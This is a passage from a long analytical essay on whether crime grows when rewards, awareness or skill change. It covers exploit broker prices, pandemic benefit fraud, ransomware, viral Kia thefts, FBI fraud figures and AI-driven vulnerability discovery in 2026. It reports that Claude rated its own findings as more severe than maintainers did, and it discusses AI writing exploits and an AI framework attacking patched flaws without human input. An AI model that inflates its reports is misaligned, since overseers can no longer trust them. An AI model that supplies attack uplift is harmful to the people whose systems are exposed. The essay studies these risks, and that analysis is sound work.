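Sridhar and Ng found that, after adjustments, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the "other" category, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. These gaps are large, since the median programme receives four. Flaws in these companies are easier to turn into money illegally, so some finders may be keeping or selling them instead of reporting them. But the companies that lose most from an attack also have the most reason to defend themselves, so researchers may report fewer flaws because there are fewer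 to find. The data cannot separate these explanations, and the estimates are uncertain.

### Why the best exploits cost millions

Brokers' advertised prices have risen steeply. In September 2016 the broker Zerodium raised its top price for a way into a fully updated iPhone from $500,000 to $1.5 million (Reisinger, 2016, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*). By 2023 it was offering up to $2 million for an iPhone exploit that works without any action by the victim, and up to $2.5 million for an Android one (Paganini, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). The Dubai broker Crowdfense set aside $30 million for exploits in 2024, and ForkLog later listed its top offers as $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one.

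Software makers have raised their bounties too. Apple was offering $2 million for an exploit of this kind by October 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

All of these figures are advertised maximums, and actual payments can be much smaller. Williams received about $1.3 million for his eight stolen exploits, or roughly $160,000 each, from a broker that had publicly offered $20 million for the most valuable exploits. The comparison is loose, because his exploits may have been less valuable types and he didn't have to spend months building them. A broker also gets cheap publicity from a huge offer that hardly anyone can claim.

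A high price could mean that very few people have the skill to make such an exploit. It could also mean that many people do, but few will sell it to that buyer and keep it from everyone else, in which case the potential supply would be large.

Comparing what different buyers pay for similar exploits can help separate difficulty from other influences on price. In 2023 Operation Zero raised its top offer for a full set of iPhone or Android exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, SecurityWeek reported. That was at least eight times what Zerodium was offering for similar exploits. The technical work is much the same whoever the buyer is, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. Operation Zero attributed the price to high demand. It also said that the end user was a country outside NATO, which would put off many Western researchers, and sellers might expect legal trouble.

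The other comparison is between the prices one buyer offers for different exploits. Paganini's list shows that Operation Zero was also offering up to $200,000 for flaws in two makes of firewall and up to $150,000 for one in Microsoft Word. Its top price for a phone exploit was a hundred times its top price for a firewall flaw. Researchers' objections to supplying Russia don't explain this difference, since they should apply to all of these sales. A phone exploit is certainly worth more to a spy, but if thousands of people could make one, they would undercut each other until the price fell well below its value to the buyer. The remaining gap therefore suggests that few people have the skill to make one.

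The two comparisons suggest that both skill and willingness are scarce at the top of the market. They don't reliably measure how scarce, because the prices are offers rather than sales.

Exclusivity also raises the price, because a broker who wants a flaw to stay secret has to pay the finder not to report it or sell it again. When Apple offers $2 million, a broker must usually offer more, even if the exploit is no harder to make than it was the year before. Apple's own price is a somewhat better guide to the skill required, because few people have moral objections to helping Apple fix its phones. But Apple may also have raised its bounty to compete with brokers.

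Some of what governments pay for a flaw goes to brokers instead of the person who found it. DeSombre Bernsen, who consulted about thirty people from government, industry and security research, found that brokers with government connections drive up costs in the United States and its closest intelligence allies. Finders and buyers often have no safe way to meet, so brokers charge for introducing them. A high price can therefore reflect a lack of trust, even when enough people have the skill to find flaws.

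### Do rising prices show that discovery is still hard?

Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that AI has not made flaws easy to discover, because the new supply would have pushed prices down. Instead, the top price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and to between $7 million and $9 million now, while automatic tools for finding flaws kept improving. In his view, the valuable flaws are those that only one party knows about, and a flaw that a public model finds at the first request is worth almost nothing because every other user of the model can find it too.

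DeSombre Bernsen's interviews offer some support. She found that zero-day exploitation, the use of flaws unknown to the software's maker, was becoming "more difficult, opaque, and expensive". But her interviews ended in March 2025, about a year before Mythos Preview's cheap search of OpenBSD, and many of the people she consulted work in an industry that benefits when governments believe exploits are expensive.

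Vlcek has a commercial interest too. He writes for AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding flaws, and his article ends by offering readers an audit of their code. AISLE gains if customers believe that a public model cannot find the flaws that matter most. This doesn't make him wrong, but rising prices are weaker evidence than he suggests, because prices also rise when demand grows. ForkLog attributes part of the increase to new buyers with more money. If governments wanted three times as many exploits, the price could rise even as each one became easier to find.

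ForkLog reports that Apple and Google now update their software more often, which shortens the life of an exploit. A government that wants constant access to a phone must then buy replacements more often, and this extra demand could also raise prices even if flaws take no longer to find.

Vlcek accepts that AI has made it easy to find shallow flaws, especially in code nobody had examined closely, and to rebuild exploits for flaws that are already public. In 2026 some owners cut or closed their bounty programmes, while the top broker prices stayed in the millions. Bounties for shallow flaws and broker prices for top exploits are each a poor guide to how hard the other kind of flaw is to find. A high price for an iPhone exploit doesn't mean a small company's neglected server is hard to break into, and most criminals don't need the iPhone exploit.

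## Fraud, ransomware and car theft: crimes that grew when the reward or the publicity changed

Bug bounties show how people respond to legal pay. Offenders are harder to study, because nobody can raise the reward for a crime to see what happens. But occasionally a new law, technology or fashion changes what offenders gain from a crime while the skill it takes stays about the same.

### Unemployment benefits in the pandemic

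Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal rules. *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (Weidinger and Simon, 2024) suggests that fraud was limited before 2020 because it was complicated and paid little. A fraudster needed the claimant's details and a former employer who would confirm the person's wages and departure.

In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July, and it later added $300 a week. Someone who collected the full first supplement on one false claim would have made about $10,000 in four months, on top of the basic benefit. Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed and others the ordinary system excluded. Many of them had no employer to vouch for them, so for the first nine months they could certify their own eligibility. MeriTalk reports that the programme did not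 require them to verify their identity in that period.

The states were also overwhelmed. In the first three months of the pandemic they handled 15 times as many claims as a year earlier, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic* (2024). Many states moved staff from fraud detection to claims processing. Some also dropped the usual one-week wait for payment, which had given officials time to check claims.

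Making a false claim took little new skill. Fraudsters filled in an online form, often with somebody else's personal details, and criminals already traded such details before the pandemic.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud in unemployment benefits came to between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of the total paid. Before the pandemic, the average was about 3.3 per cent over roughly the five years to March 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary*.

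Those percentages come from different methods and cover different programmes. A fairer comparison uses only the Labor Department's audits of randomly chosen payments in the regular programme. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) reports that the fraud rate in those audits reached almost 8.6 per cent in the year from July 2020. Total payments had also grown, so annual fraud losses in the regular programme rose about tenfold, from under $1 billion to $8.5 billion.

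The Labor Department said that GAO's overall estimate was probably too high. By May 2023 the states had formally identified only $5.3 billion of fraud across all programmes. But that count must be far too low, because the department's audits imply more fraud than that in a single year of a single programme.

Because the reward and the checks changed together, the total cannot show which mattered more. Comparing programmes helps a little, because claimants in all of them could get the supplement, but only the new one relied so heavily on self-certification. In a rough calculation, the American Enterprise Institute attributes $51 billion to $86 billion of the fraud to the new programme and $49 billion to all the others. It also finds that the new programme lost a larger share of its money to fraud than any earlier unemployment programme. The missing checks therefore seem to have added a good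 deal of fraud. But the $49 billion is also far above the old level, even though employers in those programmes were still supposed to confirm people's past work. The higher reward and overworked staff who let more false claims through probably each explain part of that increase.

### Organised rings and ordinary claimants

Isaacs and Whittaker (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance*, distinguish eligibility fraud, in which a real claimant lies about their circumstances, from identity fraud, in which someone claims in another person's name. Eligibility fraud was much more common before the pandemic. Weidinger and Simon note that the category of errors that included fraudulent schemes made up less than 3 per cent of improper payments in the two years before 2020. Improper payments were about a tenth of all benefits, so such schemes took at most about 0.3 per cent of benefits. Most of the 3.3 per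 cent must have gone to people who, for example, kept claiming after finding work.

The pandemic attracted a different kind of offender. Of the 45 prosecutions from 2020 that the accountability committee examined, 35 involved stolen identities and 29 involved two or more conspirators. In the largest case, eight people near Atlanta took more than $30 million. One, a healthcare worker, sold patients' personal details to the others. In Washington state, the auditor identified almost $643 million in claims made with stolen identities and another $460 million in claims that looked suspicious, according to GAO.

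Prosecutors prefer large cases, so organised crime is probably overrepresented among the 45. A person who invented a small business to get a few months of benefits was much less likely to end up in court. The offenders GAO lists also include prison inmates, government employees and international groups that the Secret Service found using stolen identities.

The healthcare worker is a clear example of latent supply. The worker had presumably been able to copy patient records for years, but the records became much more valuable once a name and a Social Security number could produce thousands of dollars in benefits. The international groups are a less clear example, because they may already have been using stolen identities for other frauds, such as false tax refunds. If so, some of the new crime replaced old crime, and the total number of criminals may have grown much less than the losses in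 this one programme.

The losses also don't show how many people took part. If every offender had stolen as much per person as the Atlanta ring, about 27,000 people could have stolen $100 billion. If each had taken $15,000, it would have taken almost seven million people. The first number would be consistent with a small group of criminals finding a better target. The second would mean that a noticeable share of American adults were willing to commit fraud when it was easy and paid well. The true number is probably between the two, but the fraud estimates are in dollars, so they can't narrow it down.

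Few offenders faced charges. By September 2022, investigations by the Labor Department's inspector general had led to charges against just over 1,000 people. In Becker's terms, the gain had risen while the chance of conviction was very low, and potential offenders may have noticed both.

The temporary programmes expired in September 2021, but five years later state agencies still work in a riskier environment with frequent fraud, according to *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026). If the reward had changed only offenders' willingness, fraud would have returned to about its old level. But during the boom, offenders also learned how each state's system worked and built up stocks of identities, which remained useful afterwards. A temporary reward can therefore permanently increase offenders' ability, and an observer who looked only at the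 years after 2021 might think they had always had it.

### Ransomware before and after cryptocurrency

Ransomware locks a victim's files or computer until the victim pays. In 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed out thousands of floppy disks that locked the recipients' files or computers, and he demanded payment by mail to an address in Panama. Prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of blackmail, but he was unfit to stand trial (Open Forum, *Your money or your digital life*).

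Popp's program had a weakness that let experts undo the damage. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung of Columbia University published a design without this weakness. According to Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga*, they assumed that victims would pay in electronic money that did not yet exist, and other specialists at the conference received the idea poorly. Young and Yung later told the story in *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware*.

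Anyone with the right training could read the design from 1996 onward, and Young and Yung published a book on the subject in 2004, but ransomware that encrypted files remained a minor crime until about 2013. In the meantime, criminals had more success with cruder programs that only blocked the screen. Kaspersky calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of these blockers. Many of them asked for a small payment through a premium-rate text message, a method that could hardly carry a ransom of a million dollars.

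According to Open Forum, criminals who wanted to use ransomware in 1996 still lacked a way to communicate that was hard to monitor and a way to receive money outside the regulated financial system. The Tor network provided the first in 2004, and cryptocurrency provided the second from about 2013. This order of events suggests that payment was the limiting factor. Encrypting ransomware became a large business only when victims could pay in bitcoin, by which time the design had been public for 17 years and Tor had existed for nine.

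This also fits Herley's account of bank theft, in which the supply of money mules limited how much criminals could steal. A ransomware victim who pays in cryptocurrency sends the money directly and irreversibly to the criminal, who needs no mules. Programmers who already knew how to infect thousands of computers could now earn much more from them. CryptoLocker, which set off the boom in 2013, came from a group that was already using a large network of infected computers to steal from bank accounts.

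But cryptocurrency cannot be the whole explanation. Bitcoin began in 2009, four years before the boom, although few victims would have known how to buy any in its early years. CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid cash vouchers, so the first wave might have happened on a smaller scale without bitcoin. The owner of a home computer could pay a few hundred dollars in vouchers, but a hospital or a pipeline company could not easily pay millions that way.

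Safe havens can't explain why ransomware took off when it did, because the protection they offered had changed little. Russia, the haven people blame most, does not extradite its citizens, and Russian-speaking groups had stolen from Western banks throughout the 2000s with little fear of arrest. Safe havens may still have been necessary, since cryptocurrency might have produced a much smaller industry if every country had arrested ransomware gangs promptly.

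The other main rival explanation is ransomware as a service, in which developers rent their software to other criminals for a share of the ransoms. It became common only around 2015 and 2016, too late to have started the boom, but it probably explains much of the later growth. It is also a form of uplift, because the people who rent the software do not have to write it. Ransomware therefore seems to have been limited first by the lack of a practical way for victims to pay, and then by a shortage of skilled programmers. Better software would have added few attacks until victims could pay, but after that anyone who could get the software could make money.

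An AI system that wrote ransomware would probably have done little harm in 2005 but might have done a great deal in 2015.

### Stolen Hyundais and Kias

Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without an electronic immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key, across roughly two dozen models from 2011 to 2022. During the pandemic, people posted videos on social media showing how to exploit this weakness, and a wave of thefts followed, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. By 2023, insurance claims for stolen Hyundais and Kias were several times as frequent as in 2020.

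Thieves had left a simple method largely unused for years, then thousands of people took it up within months, even though the cars had not changed or suddenly become several times more valuable. The videos may have caused this by teaching a skill, making people aware of an opportunity, or offering a social reward.

The videos supplied skill in a narrow sense, since few teenagers would have worked out the method alone. But a skill that someone can learn from a short clip was never much of a barrier. Anyone who seriously wanted to steal one of these cars in 2015 could have found out how, or asked someone who knew, but most people didn't know there was an easy method to find.

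Dividing people into those who can commit a crime and those who cannot does not account well for awareness. Someone who could learn a method in ten minutes but does not know it exists is left out of any count of able people, even though almost everyone could learn it that quickly. The pool of potential car thieves was tiny if it included only people who already knew the method, but enormous if it included everyone who could quickly learn it, and the larger count better predicted what happened.

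Social reward probably mattered as well. Professional thieves already knew how to steal cars but had shown little interest in Hyundais and Kias, which were worth less for resale or parts than many other vehicles. The new thieves were often teenagers who drove the cars for fun, filmed themselves and abandoned them. Someone who wanted an audience had more reason to steal a Kia in 2022 than in 2015, because thousands of strangers would watch the video. Fewer teenagers would probably have stolen cars if the videos had taught them how but offered no audience.

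These explanations are hard to separate because the same clip did all three things. Comparing places where people saw written instructions with places where they saw other teenagers driving stolen cars would help, but nobody controlled who saw what. The pandemic is a further complication because schools had closed, teenagers had more free time, and thefts of other makes also rose, though by much less. A general rise in delinquency cannot explain why the increase was so concentrated in two brands, but it may have made the increase larger than the same videos would have caused in 2018.

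The companies began to offer a software upgrade in February 2023. IIHS reports that the upgrade cut theft rates by more than half, citing research by its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute. Owners also received a window sticker to warn off thieves. The upgrade did not reduce anyone's wish for attention, so its success shows that the wave depended on the cars being easy to steal, even if that alone had not been enough to start one.

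Total thefts may have fallen less than thefts of upgraded cars. By December 2023 only about 30 per cent of eligible vehicles had the new software. A thief who noticed a sticker could often find a car without one nearby, which would have lowered thefts of upgraded cars and raised thefts of the others. Owners who arranged the upgrade may also have parked more carefully.

A chatbot that explained such a method in private would teach the skill without providing an audience. It might also make fewer people aware of the method, because people have to think of a question before they ask it, whereas the videos reached teenagers who had never considered stealing a car. An experiment that measured how well volunteers follow a chatbot's instructions would capture the effect of teaching the skill, but not the effects of audience or awareness.

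### Online fraud before and after chatbots

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has collected reports of online crime since 2000. Losses reported to it rose fivefold, from about $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Language models became widely available midway through this period, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
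|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2022 | 800,944 | $10.3 billion | $12,900 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | $19,300 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

Losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, before capable chatbots could have had much effect. They grew by about 57 per cent a year over those two years and by about 27 per cent a year over the next three. In dollars, the annual increase was about $3 billion in the first period and $3.5 billion in the second. Neither measure shows a sharp break after 2022.

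Some of the growth also appears to have earlier causes. The center received 288,000 complaints in 2015, and the number jumped during the pandemic, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. People spent more time online then, which gave criminals more opportunities to reach them.

From 2020 to 2025 complaints rose only 27 per cent, while the average loss roughly quadrupled. Most of the growth in losses therefore came from larger thefts rather than more thefts. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that investment fraud accounted for nearly half of the money lost to online scams in 2025. In a typical case the criminal spends weeks winning the victim's trust, then persuades them to put their savings into a fake investment.

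Cryptocurrency probably helped these schemes for the same reason it helped ransomware, and also because a bank may question a customer who wires $200,000 abroad. In 2025 victims filed 181,565 complaints that involved cryptocurrency, with losses of more than $11 billion, over half of total reported losses. Some of these victims would have lost money even without cryptocurrency, so it did not cause all of these losses.

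The FBI's 2025 report was the first to give AI its own section. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of almost $893 million. That is about 4 per cent of all losses. Even if all of this money was lost only because of AI, and AI played no part in 2024's losses, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase in total losses from 2024 to 2025 and about a twentieth of the increase since 2020.

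The FBI's figure of $893 million for AI-enabled fraud in 2025 covers only complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. A victim may recognise a cloned voice afterwards, but someone who received fluent messages for six weeks usually cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote them. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) therefore describes the figure as a minimum.

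The reported figure is probably a lower bound on the losses in which criminals used AI, but it could exceed the losses that AI caused. A criminal who writes messages with a chatbot might have taken the same money with a prepared script or a hired writer. Suppose that the true losses involving AI were five times the reported figure, or about $4.5 billion, and that a third of them would not have happened without AI. AI would then have caused about $1.5 billion of losses in 2025, or 7 per cent of the total. Both assumptions are invented, and a reader who thinks AI is now essential to large scams could reasonably choose higher ones. The FBI's totals do not show the sudden surge that some people expected from cheap AI text and voice, but a gradual effect of several billion dollars could easily go unnoticed in them.

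Under-reporting also makes the totals uncertain. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, says the reported losses are probably a fraction of the real ones. Many victims are ashamed, and others see no point in filing a complaint. If the reported fraction stayed constant, the true losses also grew fivefold. If it rose, because more people had heard of the center or because larger losses are more likely to be reported, part of the apparent growth is due to better reporting. A rise in the reported fraction from 10 to 20 per cent would double the recorded losses even if the true losses stayed the same.

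### Rewards that rose without a crime wave

Benefit fraud, ransomware and the Kia thefts are well known because they grew so much. If the reward for a crime rises but the crime doesn't become more common, hardly anyone writes a report about it. Famous crime waves therefore show that there can be many people who would commit a crime if the reward rose, but not how often this is the case. Suppose that rewards rose sharply for 100 crimes and only five of them surged. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that offenders always respond, although the other 95 crimes did not surge.

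A fairer method is to find cases where the reward rose, then check whether crime rose too. In the recession that began in 2007, Congress extended unemployment benefits so that people in some states could claim for up to 99 weeks. Claims reached 12 million a week, then a record. A successful false claim could be paid for much longer than usual, but there was no wave of organised fraud comparable to the one in the pandemic. Weidinger and Simon say that fraud was not a major cause of improper payments before the pandemic.

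The difference in checks is one likely reason. Claimants in that recession still needed a work history that an employer could confirm, whereas in 2020 millions could vouch for themselves. But the reward was also smaller, since the weekly supplement was $25 rather than $600, and a thief who expects to be found out within a month gains little from being able to claim for two years. Officials may also have missed some identity fraud because they weren't looking for it. So the case is only moderate evidence that a larger reward adds little fraud while good checks remain.

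The average American car became more expensive between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, yet car thefts fell from about 1.7 million in 1991 to about 700,000 in 2014. Most kinds of crime fell in those years, so car theft would probably have declined somewhat anyway. But manufacturers were also fitting immobilisers to a growing share of their cars, and a thief who could start an older car in a minute often couldn't start a new one, however much it was worth.

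## What happened to attacks in 2026 when AI made software flaws cheap to find

Benefit fraud and ransomware grew when the rewards changed. In 2026, AI instead made software vulnerabilities much easier to find, while the money to be made from an attack and the risk of arrest changed little. If a lack of skill had been holding attackers back, attacks should have risen steeply.

### What people expected

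Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited flaws for a living for 15 years, expected a steep rise in attacks. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published in March 2026, he argued that software was safe partly because of good engineering and partly because of a "scarcity of elite attention". The few people able to find the most serious flaws concentrated on valuable, high-status targets such as browsers. They rarely bothered with the routers, printers and databases that regional banks and hospitals depend on. A criminal could earn a ransom by breaking into one of these, but a reliable browser exploit was worth far more.

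Ptacek thinks AI agents make this attention almost free, so attackers no longer need to choose their targets carefully. He worried more about equipment that someone has to repair in person than about Chrome and the iPhone, which experts maintain and which update automatically. One veteran he consulted doubted the change would be so easy, because layered defences would keep exploits hard to write even after flaws became easy to find.

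The same reasoning applies to much everyday technology, such as a small firm's email server, a toy drone or an internet-connected alarm clock. Like bank accounts with weak passwords, these are safe only while attacking them costs more than it earns.

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe expected a much smaller effect because attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want, and most already get it through phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws. A tool that finds new flaws doesn't remove an obstacle for them. Saxe added that convincing chatbots and cloned voices had become almost free without causing the surge in fraud that many people predicted. One reader objected that reported fraud losses had risen fivefold since 2020, although much of that rise came before capable chatbots.

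Saxe accepts that a shortage of new flaws may be holding back some groups, and thinks researchers should work out which groups. A government trying to enter one well-defended network is a likely example, since phishing may fail there and old flaws have probably been fixed.

### The new supply of flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at computer security. The company gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, which was meant to fix important software before attackers had similar models. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times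 as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Besides searching OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They found several important flaws and a less serious one that everyone had missed for 16 years.

Mythos Preview improved even more at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

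In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks that Mythos was a major advance in exploit development. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, the new supply of discovered flaws was never confined to Anthropic's partners.

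The largest totals also include many findings that nobody has checked. Anthropic had 37,966 candidates from open-source software by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, including duplicates and problems the maintainers chose not to fix. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, who had patched 629.

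Claude also tended to overrate the severity of the flaws it found. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

Low-quality reports overwhelmed some bug bounties. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 1 October Google suspended the bounty for its open-source projects until 2027. The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and "the vast majority" were invalid. AI had made it easy to write a plausible report, so people could send in hundreds of guesses and leave Google to check them. The suspension is therefore poor evidence that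 real flaws had become plentiful in Google's code.

### How much exploitation rose

Google and VulnCheck both count the vulnerabilities that attackers have used, with quite different results. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) lists 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

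Garrity found that VulnCheck's count of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose only 10 per cent from the previous six months, to 495, in the first half of 2026, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45 per cent. The exploited share was 1.4 per cent, down from an implied share of about 1.8 or 1.9 per cent in the second half of 2025. If the share had stayed the same, attackers would have started to exploit about 650 flaws.

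Google's result needs a late-2025 baseline, because the rise from January to August cannot be measured against a yearly average. Markovic reports that attackers exploited about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, which implies about 61,000 disclosures in eight months, or 7,600 a month. VulnCheck's figures imply about 4,100 a month in late 2025. From that baseline, disclosures rose by nearly 90 per cent.

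| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to August 2026, against 2025 | First half of 2026, against second half of 2025 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 141 | 495 |
| Growth in exploited vulnerabilities per month | 67% | 10% |
| Growth in disclosures per month | about 87% | 45% |
| Growth in exploitation for each 1% growth in disclosures | about 0.8% | about 0.2% |

Exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure in both datasets, but in Google's it nearly kept pace. From VulnCheck's count alone, attackers would seem to have mostly ignored the new flaws, while Google's suggests that they exploited almost the same proportion of disclosed flaws as before.

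### Why the two counts differ

VulnCheck adds a vulnerability to its list when the first evidence of an attack appears, even if the flaw has been public for ten years. It also draws on many sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were the first to report an attack on at least one flaw, and Patchstack, which specialises in the website software WordPress, was first for 70 flaws. Google's comparison covers only vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, and whose exploitation Google tracked. It probably misses many attacks on obscure website plugins.

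Because of this rule, Google's count would rise if attackers merely switched from old flaws to new ones. VulnCheck's figures show some sign of a switch. The table below groups the newly exploited flaws it counted by how long they had been public. The 2025 total of 884 is halved to give a six-month average.

| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | Average half-year in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
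|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication, or not yet published | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year | 160 | 148 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

All the growth was in flaws that attackers began to use within a year after publication. Attacks on flaws not yet public fell slightly, although easier discovery should have helped these attacks most.

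The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may well have become faster, but the median could have fallen even if they had not, because with 45 per cent more new CVEs, a larger share of the flaws available to them was recent. Garrity also grouped flaws by publication date and found that attackers exploited roughly 200 from the first half of 2026 within 31 days, close to the 194 he gives for 2025 and the 196 for 2024. The table's average for 2025 is lower, at 168, so whether early exploitation rose depends on the months compared.

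VulnCheck's count also stops in June, whereas Google's includes July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-day exploitation averaged eight cases a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, but reached 22 in August. Without August, the 2026 average would be between nine and ten. August could be the start of the wave that Ptacek predicted or just a bad month.

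The evidence so far only weakly supports his prediction that attackers would turn to neglected equipment. Website systems, which are unglamorous targets, made up a third of VulnCheck's list, a higher share than in the past. But security companies have catalogued WordPress flaws much more thoroughly since 2024, so part of the long-term growth comes from better records. Google found that 14 per cent of exploited flaws were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network, but attackers have favoured these for years. Researchers also disclosed more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related software in 2026, but Google could confirm attacks on only a handful.

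### Attackers used what defenders published

Most of the growth in Google's count came from *n-days*, publicly known vulnerabilities with a patch that many users have not yet installed. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, so the other 37 vulnerabilities in that year's count were n-days, or about three a month. In 2026 there were between six and seven n-days a month.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public announcements and quickly build exploits from them. If so, AI has supplied a scarce skill, though it is exploiting known flaws rather than finding new ones. But while N-day exploitation roughly doubled, the number of publicly disclosed flaws nearly doubled too, so attackers could have produced most of the rise with their old methods.

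A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software shows how discovery by defenders can help attackers. Hacktron AI's research agent found the flaw on its own. Within four days of the public announcement, one group was exploiting it, and five more joined in within a week. None of them needed the ability to find the flaw, because the announcement had made its location public.

Newer figures also show that serious flaws are exploited quickly. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited vulnerabilities of high or critical severity between July and September, and exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median is much longer, at 80 days, because its data include minor flaws and very old ones.

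Rapid7 found that AI had an operational role in 8 per cent of the threat reports it followed. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets, and AI helped with tactics and execution. Christiaan Beek, who leads the company's intelligence work, said that the surge in AI-driven discovery of software flaws was real but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Like the FBI's count of AI-related fraud, the 8 per cent figure is probably too low, because AI use often leaves no visible trace.

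*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant said they had found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. Such a tool would make slow patching more dangerous, because an attacker could try to exploit each newly announced flaw without paying anyone to work on it.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, plans to give software makers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The industry norm is 90 days. A shorter deadline makes sense if other people using AI are likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but it could leave more users exposed if makers cannot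 write patches that quickly.

### Attackers did not have the best models

Early 2026 was not a clean test, because attackers and defenders did not get the same new skill at the same time. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In May, it warned that if someone released a similar model without such safeguards, exploiting flawed software would become much cheaper and easier for almost anyone. The counts for early 2026 cannot show whether that warning is right.

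Ordinary attackers did have some help from AI. Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Opus 4.6 and a very simple script to find 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. By the spring, then, anyone with access to these models could find flaws easily, but writing exploits was still hard, judging by Opus 4.6 succeeding only twice with Firefox.

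Before August, zero-day attacks rose only slightly. They should have risen sharply soon after flaws became easier to find if the difficulty of finding them had been the only thing holding attackers back. This is evidence against the idea that huge numbers of attackers were just waiting to learn where the flaws were. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when criminals can also have the exploit written for them.

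At least one criminal group was ready to try. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the group planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google stopped the attack before it began. A count of successful attacks would not include this attempt.

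### Disclosures are a poor measure of opportunity

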